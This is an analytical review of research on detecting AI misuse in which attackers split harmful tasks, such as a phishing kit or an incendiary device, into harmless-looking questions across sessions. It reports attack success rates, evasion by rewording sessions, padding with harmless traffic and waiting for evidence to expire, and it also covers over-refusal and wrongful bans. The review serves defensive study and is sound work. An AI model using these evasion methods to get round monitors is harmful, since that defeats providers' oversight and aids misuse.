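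Attackers gain less from a guarded model's help as their own model improves. The open model Qwen3-235B got 73% of the questions right alone and 73% with GPT-5's help, although help from Gemini 2.5 raised its score to 85%. The gain was also smaller on a set of 15 cybersecurity questions. Open and guarded models have both improved since, so these figures can't show how large the gain is today.

In *Magnet*, Isak and Dressman (2026) kept the pieces of each task the same and changed only how the attacker delivered them. They tested nine models with three delivery methods: all the pieces in one message, one piece after another in a single conversation, and each piece in a new session. They ran every combination of model, delivery method and harmful goal (a phishing kit or an incendiary device) 20 times, for a total of 1,080 runs. A language model graded the combined results of each run against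 a checklist, and a run succeeded if it earned at least half the points.

The average success rate was 18.7% for one message, 26% for one conversation and 37.4% for separate sessions. Among the failed runs, refusals became less common as the pieces were spread further apart, which suggests that the models were partly recognising the overall goal when they had all the pieces in context. The results differed widely between models. Using separate sessions didn't noticeably raise the success rate against Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-5.4, and GPT-5.6 Sol produced none of the components of either task.

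Liao and colleagues asked whether better models make splitting more dangerous. Their theorem compares a real model with an idealised one that has learned the distribution of answers in its training data perfectly. Let *R* be the probability that the real model's answers to *k* harmless-looking questions combine into something forbidden, and let *R*\* be the same probability for the ideal model. Then

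|*R* − *R*\*| ≤ √( ½ × (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₖ) ),

where Δᵢ measures how far the real model's answers to question *i* still differ from the ideal model's. Training reduces these gaps. Suppose there are five questions, each gap is 0.02, and the ideal model's answers would combine into something forbidden 60% of the time. The right-hand side is then about 0.22, so the real model's answers would do so at least 38% of the time. If better training cut each gap to 0.002, that minimum would rise to 53%.

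If a dangerous procedure is scattered through the training data, a model that imitates the data very closely can't be much safer than the data. The theorem doesn't imply that larger models are always more dangerous, because if the data doesn't support the procedure, *R*\* is near zero and the same inequality limits the risk.

The bound is probably too loose to be useful for long answers, because the gap for each answer adds up over its tokens. A gap of 0.01 per token becomes 1 over a hundred tokens, and five such answers make the right-hand side about 1.6, which is no limit because a probability can't exceed 1. Safety training also deliberately widens the gaps by teaching a model to refuse where its training data would supply an answer.

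Liao and colleagues also tested 600 harmful goals. One model split every goal and combined the answers, while eight others took turns answering the pieces. Within the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, judges generally found the results from larger models more useful for the harmful goal than those from the smallest. GPT-5.2 refused 1.8% of the pieces completely and 19.2% partly, yet its results scored 0.98 out of 1 on a separate scale of how specific and convincing they were. The much smaller Qwen3-0.6B still scored 0.85, so much of the score may have come from the model that combined the answers, or from lenient judges. The experiment has no baseline like Brown and colleagues' weak model working alone, so it shows differences between models but not how much any of them helped.

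### Keeping each user's most suspicious questions

To test detection, Brown and colleagues mixed pieces of the refused biology questions with pieces of biology questions that models normally answer. Llama Guard 3, scoring one piece at a time, had an AUC (another name for AUROC) of 0.60, so it would rank the harmful piece above the harmless one in about 60 of 100 pairs, compared with 50 by guessing. On jailbreak prompts, its AUC was 0.71. After the researchers trained it on a fifth of the data, its AUC rose to 0.76 on the pieces and 0.89 on the jailbreaks.

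The trained detector had learned from examples of the attack it was tested on, so 0.76 is a generous estimate of what a single-question check could do with this material. AUC also doesn't depend on how common misuse is, so a detector with a good AUC can still produce mostly false alarms when misuse is rare.

The researchers then judged users instead of single questions. They gave each simulated user between 10 and 400 past questions, scored each question with the trained Llama Guard, and kept the 30 highest-scoring ones in a buffer. A judge model read the buffer, starting with the most suspicious question, and labelled the user harmful or harmless. With a small judge (8 billion parameters), AUC rose from 0.76 for single questions to 0.79 for users. With a larger one (70 billion parameters), it rose from 0.71 to 0.86. The history therefore helped little without a model that could relate the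 questions to one another.

Even 0.86 is modest for a detector that has so much more information. If a user asked ten harmful questions whose scores were independent and followed bell curves, adding the scores would raise an AUC of 0.76 to about 0.99. The buffer probably did worse because harmless questions surrounded the harmful ones, and because the scorer tends to make the same mistake on all of a user's questions. Pramod and colleagues report an AUC of 0.95 for monitors of tasks split within one conversation, though with different data and models.

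### Keeping an inventory of capabilities

A buffer of suspicious questions can discard a piece of an attack that looked innocent when the user asked for it. Isak and Dressman's detector, Magnet, instead records what the user has obtained. Experts first list the capabilities that each kind of attack requires. After every session, a language model reads the assistant's replies and marks each listed capability 1 if the replies demonstrated it and 0 if they didn't. Magnet combines the sessions with a logical OR, so a capability is 1 in the user's inventory if it was 1 in any session.

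For the robot-builder, the list might be battery chemistry, motor torque and sensor calibration. A session about batteries gives 100, one about motors gives 010, and one about a recipe gives 000. The inventory after these three sessions is 110. Another session about batteries would leave it unchanged, and one about sensors would make it 111. Magnet flags the user once the inventory contains a chosen fraction of the components an attack requires. Reviewers can easily check the reason for a flag, for example that the user has four of the five components of an attack.

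Isak and Dressman compared Magnet with two other detectors on 336 scenarios. One judged each session separately. The other reduced the history to the 20 messages most similar to descriptions of known attacks, then judged those together. All three used the same language model and the same expert lists. The published percentages are consistent with 168 attacks and 168 other scenarios, so the counts in this table assume that split.

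| Detector | Attacks caught (of 168) | Recall | Wrong flags (of 168) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each session separately | 75 | 44.6% | 3 | 96.2% |
| Compressed history | 121 | 72.0% | 7 | 94.5% |
| Magnet's inventory | 126 | 75.0% | 6 | about 95% |

Combining sessions by either method caught at least 46 more attacks but produced three or four more wrong flags. This is the clearest evidence in the four studies that cross-session monitoring catches misuse a session-by-session judge misses. The evidence that an inventory works better than compression is much weaker, because the difference is only five attacks.

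Another of their tests suggests that a difference of five is within the noise. They copied the messages of one attack session up to 25 times to see whether the copies would crowd other evidence out of the 20-message history. On a sample of 100 attacks, the compression detector's recall fell from 59% to 43%, although it rose to 70% and 71% at some intermediate numbers of copies. Copies should not affect Magnet, yet its recall varied between 62% and 73%. If copies can't change the inventory, most of that variation must come from the language model marking the same material differently from one run to the next.

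The test also suits Magnet in particular. The researchers counted a scenario as an attack if its results satisfied at least half of a checklist of components. Magnet uses nearly the same procedure with a different model, checking whether the replies contain a set fraction of a list of components. Some scenarios counted as harmless were failed attacks. The test treated flagging them as an error, although a provider would probably want to know about those users.

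An inventory works only for attacks that an expert has thought to list. Isak and Dressman compare it to signature-based detection, which recognises known threats precisely but misses new ones. The inventory's 75% recall applies to two attacks whose components the experts already knew. An unlisted attack would escape detection unless it shared enough components with a listed one. Somebody also has to decide how finely to divide each attack. An entry as broad as "can write an email" will match nearly every user, while a very narrow one will miss small variations in method.

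### Searching for questions that share a goal

Liao and colleagues' system doesn't use a list of attacks. When a new question arrives, it searches a store of past questions for others that might serve the same goal. It then gives the whole group to a guardrail, a language model that infers the likely task and decides whether it is harmful.

The search relies on an encoder, a model that turns each question into a list of numbers so a program can measure how similar two questions are. Ordinary encoders match questions by topic, so the researchers trained a small encoder to match questions that serve the same goal, such as a project's battery question and its motor question. Tested on reworded questions from tasks it had not trained on, this encoder returned an average of 65% of a task's other questions in its top ten results. The best general encoder, more than 25 times larger, returned 59%.

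The test set contained 334 tasks, half of them harmful, and each task had six questions on average. The next table gives recall on harmful tasks for four guardrails. The last column shows recall when the search is replaced with a perfect one that always returns questions from the right task.

| Guardrail | 1 retrieved question | 3 retrieved | 5 retrieved | 5 from the right task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
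| Qwen3-4B | 53.8% | 64.4% | 72.0% | 73.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 52.1% | 66.1% | 74.1% | 76.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 38.8% | 53.0% | 58.5% | 62.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.5% | 66.0% | 76.5% | 77.5% |

Retrieving five questions instead of one raised recall by 18 to 27 percentage points. With five, precision was between 86% and 95%. The largest guardrail had the best precision and the worst recall, which may only mean that it has a higher threshold for calling something harmful. The researchers didn't adjust the guardrails to a common false-positive rate, so the results don't show which one is better at distinguishing harmful from harmless content.

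With five retrieved questions, a perfect search would improve recall by only one to four points. Since an average task has six questions, a perfect search often gives the guardrail the entire task, yet the guardrail still misses 22% to 38% of harmful tasks. The main obstacle in this test was therefore recognising the harm in a complete set of questions. A stronger guardrail, or one that also read the answers, might do better.

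The test made detection easier than it would be in practice, because it checked each question with all the other pieces, including later steps, already in the store. When a real user asks the first question, none of the other pieces are there yet. Users also share the store, so a search can return questions from unrelated people.

### When a longer history hides the attack

*Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) tested whether a provider can avoid the problem of selecting evidence by giving a capable model the complete log. The test used simulated AI agents that work for a business under a written job description, such as answering customers' questions. There were 26 attack scenarios (each of a different kind), 14 ordinary harmless ones, and 14 harmless ones built to resemble attacks, such as a long series of routine approvals that ends in one more request.

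One detector judged each session separately, a second read the full log in one pass, and a third read a buffer of up to 50 entries chosen for how unusual they were. All three used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge. Azarafrooz then had a stronger model reword the attack sessions that the first detector had flagged. The model made up to six attempts per session to evade that detector while keeping details such as file paths and web addresses.

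| Detector | Attacks caught (of 26) | After rewording (of 26) | False alarms, ordinary (of 14) | False alarms, attack-like (of 14) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each session separately | 26 | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Full log | 23 | 13 | 0 | 7 |
| Buffer of 50 | 25 | 19 | 0 | 3 |

The separate judge caught every attack in the original scenarios, but it also flagged 12 of the 28 harmless ones. It caught 14 attacks after the rewording, and this drop was almost guaranteed because sessions were reworded until that judge approved them or the attempts ran out. The full-log detector's drop from 23 to 13 is more informative because the rewording didn't target that detector.

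After the rewording, the full-log detector caught five of the 12 attacks that the separate judge missed, but it missed six that the separate judge caught. No log filled more than 15% of the space the model had for input, so the evidence was always in its input. Azarafrooz attributes the misses to dilution, in which a few odd requests look like ordinary noise within a long run of work that looks authorised. A model reading one session at a time doesn't see that long run of work.

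These results favour giving the judge a selection from the history, but it is unclear why the buffer helped. The attack scenarios contained only 22 to 40 messages each. If an entry holds one message, a buffer of 50 entries had room for all of them. The advantage might then come from merging similar messages, from presenting the most unusual ones first, or from the prompt, which differed from the one for the full log.

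Azarafrooz warns that the numbers are too small to rank detectors reliably and that all the models came from one company. Detection is also easier when an agent has a job description. An agent that answers customers' questions has no reason to send configuration files to an outside address, but many users of a general-purpose chatbot send files to outside addresses for good reasons.

### Why harmless activity hurts in one study and barely matters in another

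Brown and colleagues found that attackers could undermine detection by asking many harmless questions. The simplest defence, a rolling window of a user's latest questions, fails badly because someone who asks one harmful question in every 40 never has two in a window of 30. Keeping the 30 most suspicious questions instead avoids this, but enough harmless questions still caused many more false alarms with every classifier they tried. Isak and Dressman report that their detectors' F1 scores stayed roughly level when they added harmless sessions to attack histories.

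The studies disagree partly because they measured different things. Brown and colleagues report precision at a threshold that catches 90% of the misuse. The second row of this table is a calculation for a fixed detector that catches 90% of harmful questions and wrongly flags 54% of harmless ones.

| Share of questions that are harmful | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 400 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
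| Precision on single questions, reported | 0.156 | 0.015 | 0.004 | 0.003 | 0.000 |
| Precision of an unchanging detector, calculated | 0.156 | 0.017 | 0.004 | 0.002 | 0.000 |
| Precision of the buffer, reported | 0.187 | 0.130 | 0.184 | 0.139 | 0.174 |

The first two rows nearly match. The single-question detector was poor from the start, and a larger share of its flags were wrong because harmless questions outnumbered harmful ones, not because it got worse at telling them apart. (The researchers also report what they call a false-positive rate, but it equals one minus precision in every case, so it is really the share of flags that are wrong.) Isak and Dressman scored whole users and didn't make attackers rarer as they added harmless sessions, so we wouldn't expect their F1 scores to fall in this way.

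The buffer's precision is low but steady, possibly because it flags almost every user. Brown and colleagues instead take the steadiness as a sign that the buffer resists dilution. When one question in 4,000 is harmful, a misuser with 400 questions has only about a 10% chance of having asked a harmful one. No detector could catch 90% of such users without flagging nearly everybody, and its precision would then equal the share of misusers in the test. If these figures come from the same histories of up to 400 questions, we can learn little about the buffer from its steady precision. Raising recall from 90% to 99% also hardly changes the precision, which is what we would expect if the buffer already flagged almost everyone.

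Padding can't hide what an attacker has already gathered from Magnet, because harmless sessions don't remove anything from its inventory. They can, however, cause Magnet to flag innocent users. Suppose an attack requires four capabilities, Magnet flags anyone who has two of them, and each harmless session has a 0.5% chance of demonstrating each one for some legitimate reason. About 5% of innocent users would have two or more after 20 sessions, and about 86% would after 200. Isak and Dressman describe adding sessions to the attack histories but not to the innocent ones, so their test probably couldn't detect this increase in false positives. A provider could limit the increase by letting old entries expire, but a patient attacker could wait for them to expire before continuing.

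The inventory can't be the whole explanation, because the compression detector has no inventory and also held up when Isak and Dressman added harmless sessions. This suggests that the difference comes partly from the data. Their harmless material included ordinary ChatGPT conversations from WildChat, a public collection, and most of those conversations have nothing to do with phishing or weapons. In Brown and colleagues' test, the harmless questions were about biology, like the harmful ones.

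Liao and colleagues tested both kinds of filler with one search system. With 50,000 unrelated WildChat questions in the store, the top search result still came from the right task 95.7% of the time. When they also added five questions per search that looked similar but served other goals, this fell to 77.2%. With further competing tasks in the store, the five encoders they compared found the right task in 51% to 62% of searches that started from a harmful question and 88% to 96% of those that started from a harmless one.

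Differences in data and measurement therefore probably explain more of the disagreement than differences between detectors. Running Magnet on Brown and colleagues' questions, with biology filler and an inventory written for the purpose, could test this. The volume of harmless traffic may still matter at a larger scale. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) found that a monitor that reads across accounts keeps its advantage as harmless traffic grows very large, but the advantage narrows.

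Similar-looking activity is the more serious problem for a provider. The history of someone who works in biology all day is the hardest kind to distinguish from biological misuse, whether that person is a misuser or an honest researcher.

### What invented histories leave out

Real misusers, including several that Anthropic disrupted, are often less careful than the simulated ones, so an exchange classifier could catch some of them without any history. Across all misusers, wider monitoring may therefore add less than the 27 to 30 percentage points in Isak and Dressman's test. It could add more for the few who split their work very carefully, and providers may worry about them most.

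The simulated innocent users are also too easy, in some respects, to distinguish from attackers. A penetration tester, whom companies pay to attack their systems, may legitimately gather every component on an expert's list for phishing. That account would probably be harder to classify correctly than an ordinary WildChat user or even a failed attack. None of the four studies followed real professionals over months.

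The range of harms tested is also narrow. Brown and colleagues tested detection on biology questions, and Isak and Dressman tested it on two goals. Azarafrooz covered 26 kinds of attack but had only one example of each. The fabricated news sites that Anthropic found would be hard to detect with an inventory, because listing "can write a news article" would also flag every newsroom.

Given these limits, the studies are better evidence of which detectors catch more on the same data than of how much misuse a provider would catch. They support combining sessions with some method of selection, but give little reason to expect a model reading an unfiltered log to do better than one reading each session separately. The best recall was similar in the three studies that report it at a working threshold: 75% for Magnet, 76.5% for Liao and colleagues' search, and 73% for Azarafrooz's buffer after rewording.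 This may be a coincidence, because the tests and thresholds differ, but each detector missed about a quarter of the attacks despite having access to all the pieces.

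## How many innocent users are flagged

About 95% of the flags from Magnet, Isak and Dressman's capability inventory were correct in a test where about half the scenarios were attacks. Almost all of a provider's accounts belong to innocent people, so the share of correct flags would probably be lower in real use.

### From a balanced test to ten million accounts

In Isak and Dressman's test, Magnet had a recall of 75% and wrongly flagged about six of 168 innocent scenarios, a false-positive rate of 3.6%.

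Suppose a provider has 10 million accounts, 1,000 of which belong to misusers. The next table applies the test results of Isak and Dressman's three detectors to this population.

| Detector | False-positive rate in the test | Misusers flagged | Innocent accounts flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each session separately | 1.8% | 446 | about 179,000 | 0.25% |
| Compressed history | 4.2% | 720 | about 417,000 | 0.17% |
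| Magnet | 3.6% | 750 | about 357,000 | 0.21% |

Magnet's precision falls from 95% to 0.2%, even though its error rates stay the same. With ten times as many misusers, precision would still be only about 2%. Compared with judging each session separately, Magnet catches 304 more misusers and flags about 179,000 more innocent accounts, or nearly 600 for each extra misuser. That last figure is uncertain because it depends on a difference of three wrong flags in the original test.

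Magnet could wrongly flag only 750 of the 9,999,000 innocent accounts if it were to produce one false flag per correct one. That is a false-positive rate of 0.0075%, almost 500 times lower than its rate in the test. A stricter threshold would lower both the false-positive rate and recall, but Isak and Dressman report results for only one setting.

A test with 168 innocent histories is too small to confirm a false-positive rate as low as 0.0075%. If a detector flags none of *n* innocent histories, we can be 95% confident that its false-positive rate is below about 3/*n*, which is 1.8% for 168 histories. Confirming a rate of 0.0075% would take about 40,000 innocent histories with none flagged.

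The 3.6% may also be wrong for real users, in either direction, because the test's innocent scenarios mixed failed attacks with ordinary ChatGPT conversations.

In Brown and colleagues' setup, the defender aims to keep the model useful for most innocent users. A detector that wrongly flagged 3.6% of them would easily meet that goal, but a provider that banned every flagged user would lock out hundreds of thousands of customers.

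### How small errors grow over a long history

Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless messages, and its errors are independent. An innocent user who sends 1,000 messages then has a 63% chance (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of being flagged at least once. At the 0.05% refusal rate that Cunningham and colleagues measured on Claude's traffic, the chance would still be 39%. One refused message is a nuisance, but suspending accounts after a single flag would eventually lock out many of the heaviest innocent users.

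An account-level rule can avoid flagging a user over a single error by requiring several flagged messages. But errors aren't really independent, because someone whose work resembles misuse will trigger the classifier repeatedly. The following table compares an ordinary user with a security engineer whose harmless messages trigger it ten times as often, assuming each sends 1,000 messages.

| Rule for flagging the account | Ordinary user (0.1% of messages) | Security engineer (1% of messages) |
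|---|---|---|
| One flagged message | 63% | over 99.9% |
| Five flagged messages at any time | 0.4% | 97% |
| Five flagged messages in the same block of 100 | under 0.001% | about 3% |

Requiring five flags almost eliminates false positives for the ordinary user but hardly reduces them for the engineer. Requiring the flags to occur close together protects both, but an attacker can also stay under that limit by spacing out the suspicious requests.

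### Whose work looks like an attack

Magnet's inventory never shrinks, so innocent users can only move closer to the threshold. Isak and Dressman also designed it to ignore users' reasons for asking, because anyone can claim to be a student or a researcher. The drawback is that explaining their reasons honestly doesn't help innocent users.

Their phishing checklist awards a point each for a login page, the target organisation's logo, a working form for usernames and passwords, and the absence of any "demo" label. A web developer who built a login page for an employer could earn all four points, and the researchers counted an attack as successful if it scored four out of eight. Magnet uses a separate list, so it wouldn't necessarily flag the developer, but that list also includes a form that captures login details.

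Their other attack sought instructions for an incendiary device and disguised its three steps as science homework, a film prop and the restoration of an oil lamp. A chemistry teacher or a novelist researching a riot could ask similar questions over a year without planning to combine the answers. Even a threshold strict enough to require every component would still flag a penetration tester who gathers them all for legitimate work.

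An average error rate can hide much higher rates for some groups of users. Claude Fable 5 hands over fewer than 5% of all sessions to an older model, but *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that it refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions in tests by the company Vals AI. These refusals came from checks during the conversation, not from account histories. An account-level monitor that counted them would have the same bias against biologists and security staff.

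Professionals and hobbyists have already lost accounts this way. On 23 October 2026, OpenAI banned a security researcher known as log4j for "cyber abuse", two days after they published an analysis of the software in their own Samsung television. OpenAI restored the account 11 days later and apologised for wrongly deactivating it, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's report *禁令解封！拆自家电视被封号，11天后OpenAI低头道歉，Anthropic不听* (2026). *Reverse Engineer Anything* (Koebler, 2026) describes other users who were warned or restricted after asking for help with reverse engineering (working out how a product operates by taking it apart). The OpenAI engineer Tarun Gogineni called the blocks "mostly accidental" and blamed difficult decision boundaries. It is unclear whether OpenAI's systems reacted to single requests or to a pattern across each account.

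### Whether context can clear people

A longer history can also count in a user's favour. A request for a phishing email looks less alarming if the user has spent months preparing security training for the same company. Anthropic makes a similar point about high-risk security work, such as breaking into a system to test it. Legitimate work differs from an attack in who is doing it and what authorisation they have, and a single request seldom shows either.

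In a June 2026 announcement quoted in the forum thread *Anthropic requires 30 day data retention for Fable and Mythos*, Anthropic said one reason for keeping data for 30 days was to reduce false positives. It has not published a measurement of any reduction. Engineers could use the data to study wrongly flagged conversations and retrain the classifier, which requires only a sample of conversations. A reviewer could also read the rest of an account's history before judging a flag, which requires that account's records.

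In Azarafrooz's experiment on simulated business agents, context seems to have cleared many of the innocent ones. False alarms fell from 12 with separate sessions to 7 with the full log and 3 with a selection from it. In Isak and Dressman's test, however, combining sessions slightly increased the number of wrong flags.

The difference in Azarafrooz's test is less likely to be due to chance, but it may not hold for consumer accounts, which lack the job descriptions that those agents had. Context probably helps most where the provider knows what normal work looks like. It is weaker evidence if an attacker can easily fake it, for example by asking a model for security training material for a few weeks before starting the attack. An attacker who steals a key also gets the owner's genuine history and doesn't need to fake one.

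Providers can also reduce false positives without using histories. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, then rewrote the classifier's rules with advice from experts and retrained it. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that this cut the number of biology requests passed to a weaker model by about 85%. Anthropic checked that the new classifier still generally caught harmful requests but gives no recall figure, so some of the reduction may be misuse that the new classifier misses. Much of the reduction was probably possible only because the original rules were so broad.

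### Checking a flag before acting on it

A second review can remove most false flags if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose a more capable model rereads the roughly 357,750 accounts that Magnet flagged in the example. If it clears 99% of the innocent accounts and mistakenly clears 10% of the misusers, 675 misusers and about 3,570 innocent accounts remain. At 20 minutes per account, human reviewers would need about 1,400 hours to check these, compared with about 119,000 hours for all the original flags.

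Five out of six remaining flags would still be wrong, so the provider couldn't safely ban people at that stage. The second model might do worse, because it would read the same history as the first, and a phishing instructor's account could easily mislead both.

Staged checking can work on single exchanges. In Cunningham and colleagues' trial of Anthropic's exchange classifiers, the full system flagged fewer than 1% of the exchanges that the first check escalated. No provider appears to have published a similar figure for accounts. Anthropic says human reviewers are still useful for confirming real misuse and clearing false positives, though under some privacy arrangements the customer's staff do this work.

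Providers can also make the first response milder. OpenAI may block a reply, send the request to a less capable model or escalate the case for enforcement, depending on severity and repeated behaviour. Google has said that misusing Gemini or Antigravity, its AI coding tool, disables only that service, and only after a warning, according to *A Google account ban just went viral* (Sharma, 2026). If that holds, a false flag wouldn't lock someone out of their email and photographs. In November 2026, a developer did lose access to a whole Google account while trying to use Antigravity, but Google said its anti-hijacking system had suspended the account by mistake and that AI use had nothing to do with it.

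### Letting old evidence expire

A provider can flag fewer innocent users by deleting old evidence. In the earlier example of an inventory with four capabilities, about 86% of innocent users reached the threshold of two within 200 sessions. If the provider cleared the inventory after every 20 sessions, about 5% would reach the threshold in any one 20-session period.

Over ten such periods, though, about 39% would reach the threshold at least once. Expiry therefore helps much less if one flag leads to a lasting penalty than if the flag expires too. Raising the threshold to all four capabilities would lower the figure for a permanent inventory from 86% to 16%. Unlike expiry, it wouldn't let attackers avoid detection by waiting, but it would miss those who needed the model for only three of the four capabilities.

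### Verified access for professionals

Verification gives a provider evidence that a conversation can't. Anyone can type that they are a penetration tester, but showing that a real company employs them to test its systems is harder. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) offers approved security professionals three levels of access with fewer blocks. Individuals can apply only for the first level. The other two are for organisations, and Anthropic limits them to 75 and 25 approved users. Some uses, such as extortion and denial-of-service attacks, remain forbidden at every level. A separate Life Sciences Verification Program covers biology.

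Some evidence suggests that verification changes what users can do. Besides the large difference OpenAI measured with Daybreak Blue, a writer at AppSec Santa (2026) found that Claude accepted the same prompt about a computer worm once Anthropic had verified the writer's organisation. In *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton describes being approved for dual-use security work a few days after applying. These accounts show that the programme can remove blocks for honest people, but not how often it turns them away or approves a criminal.

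In an earlier version of the programme's guidance, Anthropic warned that it expected to decline some eligible applicants by mistake and that approved users might still be blocked. Verification can also reduce privacy. OpenAI doesn't grant zero data retention by default to organisations in its trusted-access programme for security work, and Anthropic's earlier application form, *Cyber Use Case*, excluded organisations that had it. A security firm could therefore have to choose between fewer false alarms and keeping its clients' data away from the provider.

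Verified accounts are also more valuable to thieves because they have weaker safeguards. And the programmes do little for teachers, novelists or people who repair their own televisions, whose work may resemble misuse but who aren't in a profession that a provider checks.

### What bans and appeals reveal

Anthropic publishes the number of accounts it bans, appeals it receives and bans it reverses. These figures are the closest thing to a public measurement of its mistaken bans.

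| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans reversed | Reversals as a share of appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| Anthropic, January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% |
| Anthropic, July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| Anthropic, January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

Between the last two periods, bans and appeals both grew about eightfold, while reversals grew about 25-fold. Anthropic may have wrongly banned more people or reviewed appeals more generously.

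In the first half of 2026, Anthropic reversed 0.4% of its bans. The true share of mistakes could be much higher, because only 3.5% of banned users appealed. If the bans that weren't appealed were mistaken as often as appealed bans were reversed, Anthropic would have wrongly banned about 1.2 million accounts, or 10.6% of all those it banned. That estimate is probably too high, since someone who runs hundreds of fake accounts has little reason to appeal each ban. But reviewers may also have rejected appeals from innocent people.

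The totals are even less informative about the monitors that look for split tasks, because Anthropic also bans people for opening accounts in unsupported countries and for breaking its terms of service, and it doesn't publish a breakdown by reason. Nobody can calculate a false-positive rate from bans alone either, because that requires the number of innocent accounts Anthropic didn't ban. Anthropic could measure its mistakes much better by having new reviewers re-examine a random sample of bans for each reason, whether or not the users appealed.

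An appeal can also uphold a mistaken ban. On 5 June 2026, OpenAI restored users it had wrongly suspended, less than three hours after it began investigating, according to Pulsetic's *Some users may experience issues accessing OpenAI accounts* (2026). In *Banned for no reason, terrible support*, Madbaron (2026) complained of appealing before those accounts were restored and receiving a final rejection that support staff couldn't override. Madbaron believed that no human had read the appeal, but an OpenAI representative replied that specialists had reviewed it manually and that the ban came a day before the mass suspension. Whichever account is right, support staff couldn't reopen the case, so OpenAI's records would show the ban as correct even if it was a mistake.

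## How late the alarm comes

A provider can flag fewer innocent people by waiting for more evidence, but the model keeps answering in the meantime. Suppose someone asks for ten pieces of a harmful task each day, and the monitor needs five of them to flag the account reliably, which takes half a day. If the monitor runs once a night, that adds another half day on average, and a human reviewer may need one more day to confirm the flag. By the time the provider suspends the account, the user has about twenty answers.

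Only five of those twenty come from the need for evidence. Running the monitor after every message would save another five, and suspending the account before the review would save ten, though it would also suspend innocent users. Pramod and colleagues treat how often a monitor runs as a separate design choice from how it scores, and a provider can shorten that part of the delay by paying for more computation. Even a monitor that runs constantly can respond late. One component of *THRD* (2026), a defence against multi-turn jailbreaks, judges each reply after the user has received it and applies the judgement to the next turn. By then, as *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) points out, somebody may already have read, logged or copied the reply, and a single response from an agent can trigger irreversible actions.

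### The delay formula

Statisticians worked on this problem for factories, where an inspector wants to notice quickly when a machine starts making bad parts. The measurements follow one pattern until an unknown moment, then another. A "trigger-happy" test, as Bartroff and Tartakovsky call it in *Beyond boundaries* (2024), stops the machine when nothing is wrong, but a cautious one lets bad parts through.

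Gary Lorden proved in *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution* (1971) that when false alarms are rare, the shortest achievable average delay is roughly

delay ≈ ln(γ) / *I*.

Here γ is the average number of harmless messages between false alarms. *I* is the information in each message after misuse starts, meaning the average amount by which a harmful message raises the log-odds of misuse. Lorden measured the delay in the worst case, where the messages before the misuse make its start hardest to detect. The cumulative sum achieves this delay. *Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions* (Moustakides, 1986) proves that it is still the best test on Lorden's measure when false alarms are common.

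Suppose, for example, that the scores of harmless messages follow a bell curve, and the scores of harmful messages follow the same curve shifted upward by *d* standard deviations. Then *I* = *d*²/2.

| Shift (*d*) | AUC for one message | Information per message | Delay with one false alarm per 10,000 harmless messages | Delay with one per 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.005 | about 1,800 messages | about 2,800 |
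| 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.065 | 142 | 213 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.5 | 18 | 28 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 2 | 5 | 7 |

In Brown and colleagues' test, Llama Guard 3 had an AUC of 0.60 before training and 0.76 after. Under these assumptions, the training would cut the delay from 142 messages to 18.

Making false alarms a hundred times rarer lengthens the delay by only half, whereas halving the shift quadruples the delay. A provider can therefore shorten the delay much more by scoring each message better than by accepting more false alarms. It may also have little room to accept more, since a company that handles 200 million messages a day would get 200 false alarms daily even at the stricter setting.

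The formula is rough, especially for weak signals. With a shift of 0.1 and the looser setting, detection with a well-tuned threshold would take around 600 messages, not the 1,800 the formula gives. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) plots one simulated run in which a shift of this size begins at observation 500. A threshold of 2 caught the change 60 observations later, which was lucky, since the average delay would be roughly 200. A threshold of 1 would have raised a false alarm at observation 112.

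*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) applied the theory to a different problem, detecting when a language model starts making things up. At the same false-alarm rate, a better scorer for each token cut the delay by about 13 tokens, and adding up its scores over time cut it by only another 3 or 4.

When a task is split into perfectly disguised questions, like the robot-builder's, *I* is zero and waiting helps only if the monitor reads the questions together.

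Padding also breaks the theorem's assumption that the change persists. With a shift of 1, the total rises on average only if more than half the messages are harmful. If someone sends two harmless messages for every harmful one, the alarm sounds only after a chance run of high scores. *Many Steps into One* (2026) notes that most analyses of badly matched tests assume the total still rises, and cites one analysis's warning that the delay can exceed the usual time between false alarms.

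The provider could retune the test for attackers who send one harmful message in ten, but the information per message would then drop from 0.5 to about 0.007. By the formula, these attackers would get up to seven times as many harmful answers before the alarm as attackers who didn't pad their conversations with harmless messages.

### What the user already has

For a split task, the number of messages matters less than the number of pieces. Suppose a task has seven pieces, the median in Pramod and colleagues' tasks. A monitor checks each request before the model answers and flags the account at the *k*th piece it recognises. Suppose also that an innocent user has an independent 10% chance of asking for each piece at some point.

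| Flag at piece | Pieces the user has by then, if the monitor recognises all of them | Misusers flagged before getting the seventh piece, if it recognises 80% | Innocent accounts flagged, out of 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | over 99.9% | 1.5 million |
| 3 | 2 | 99.5% | 257,000 |
| 4 | 3 | 97% | 27,000 |
| 5 | 4 | 85% | 1,800 |
| 6 | 5 | 58% | 64 |
| 7 | 6 | 21% | 1 |

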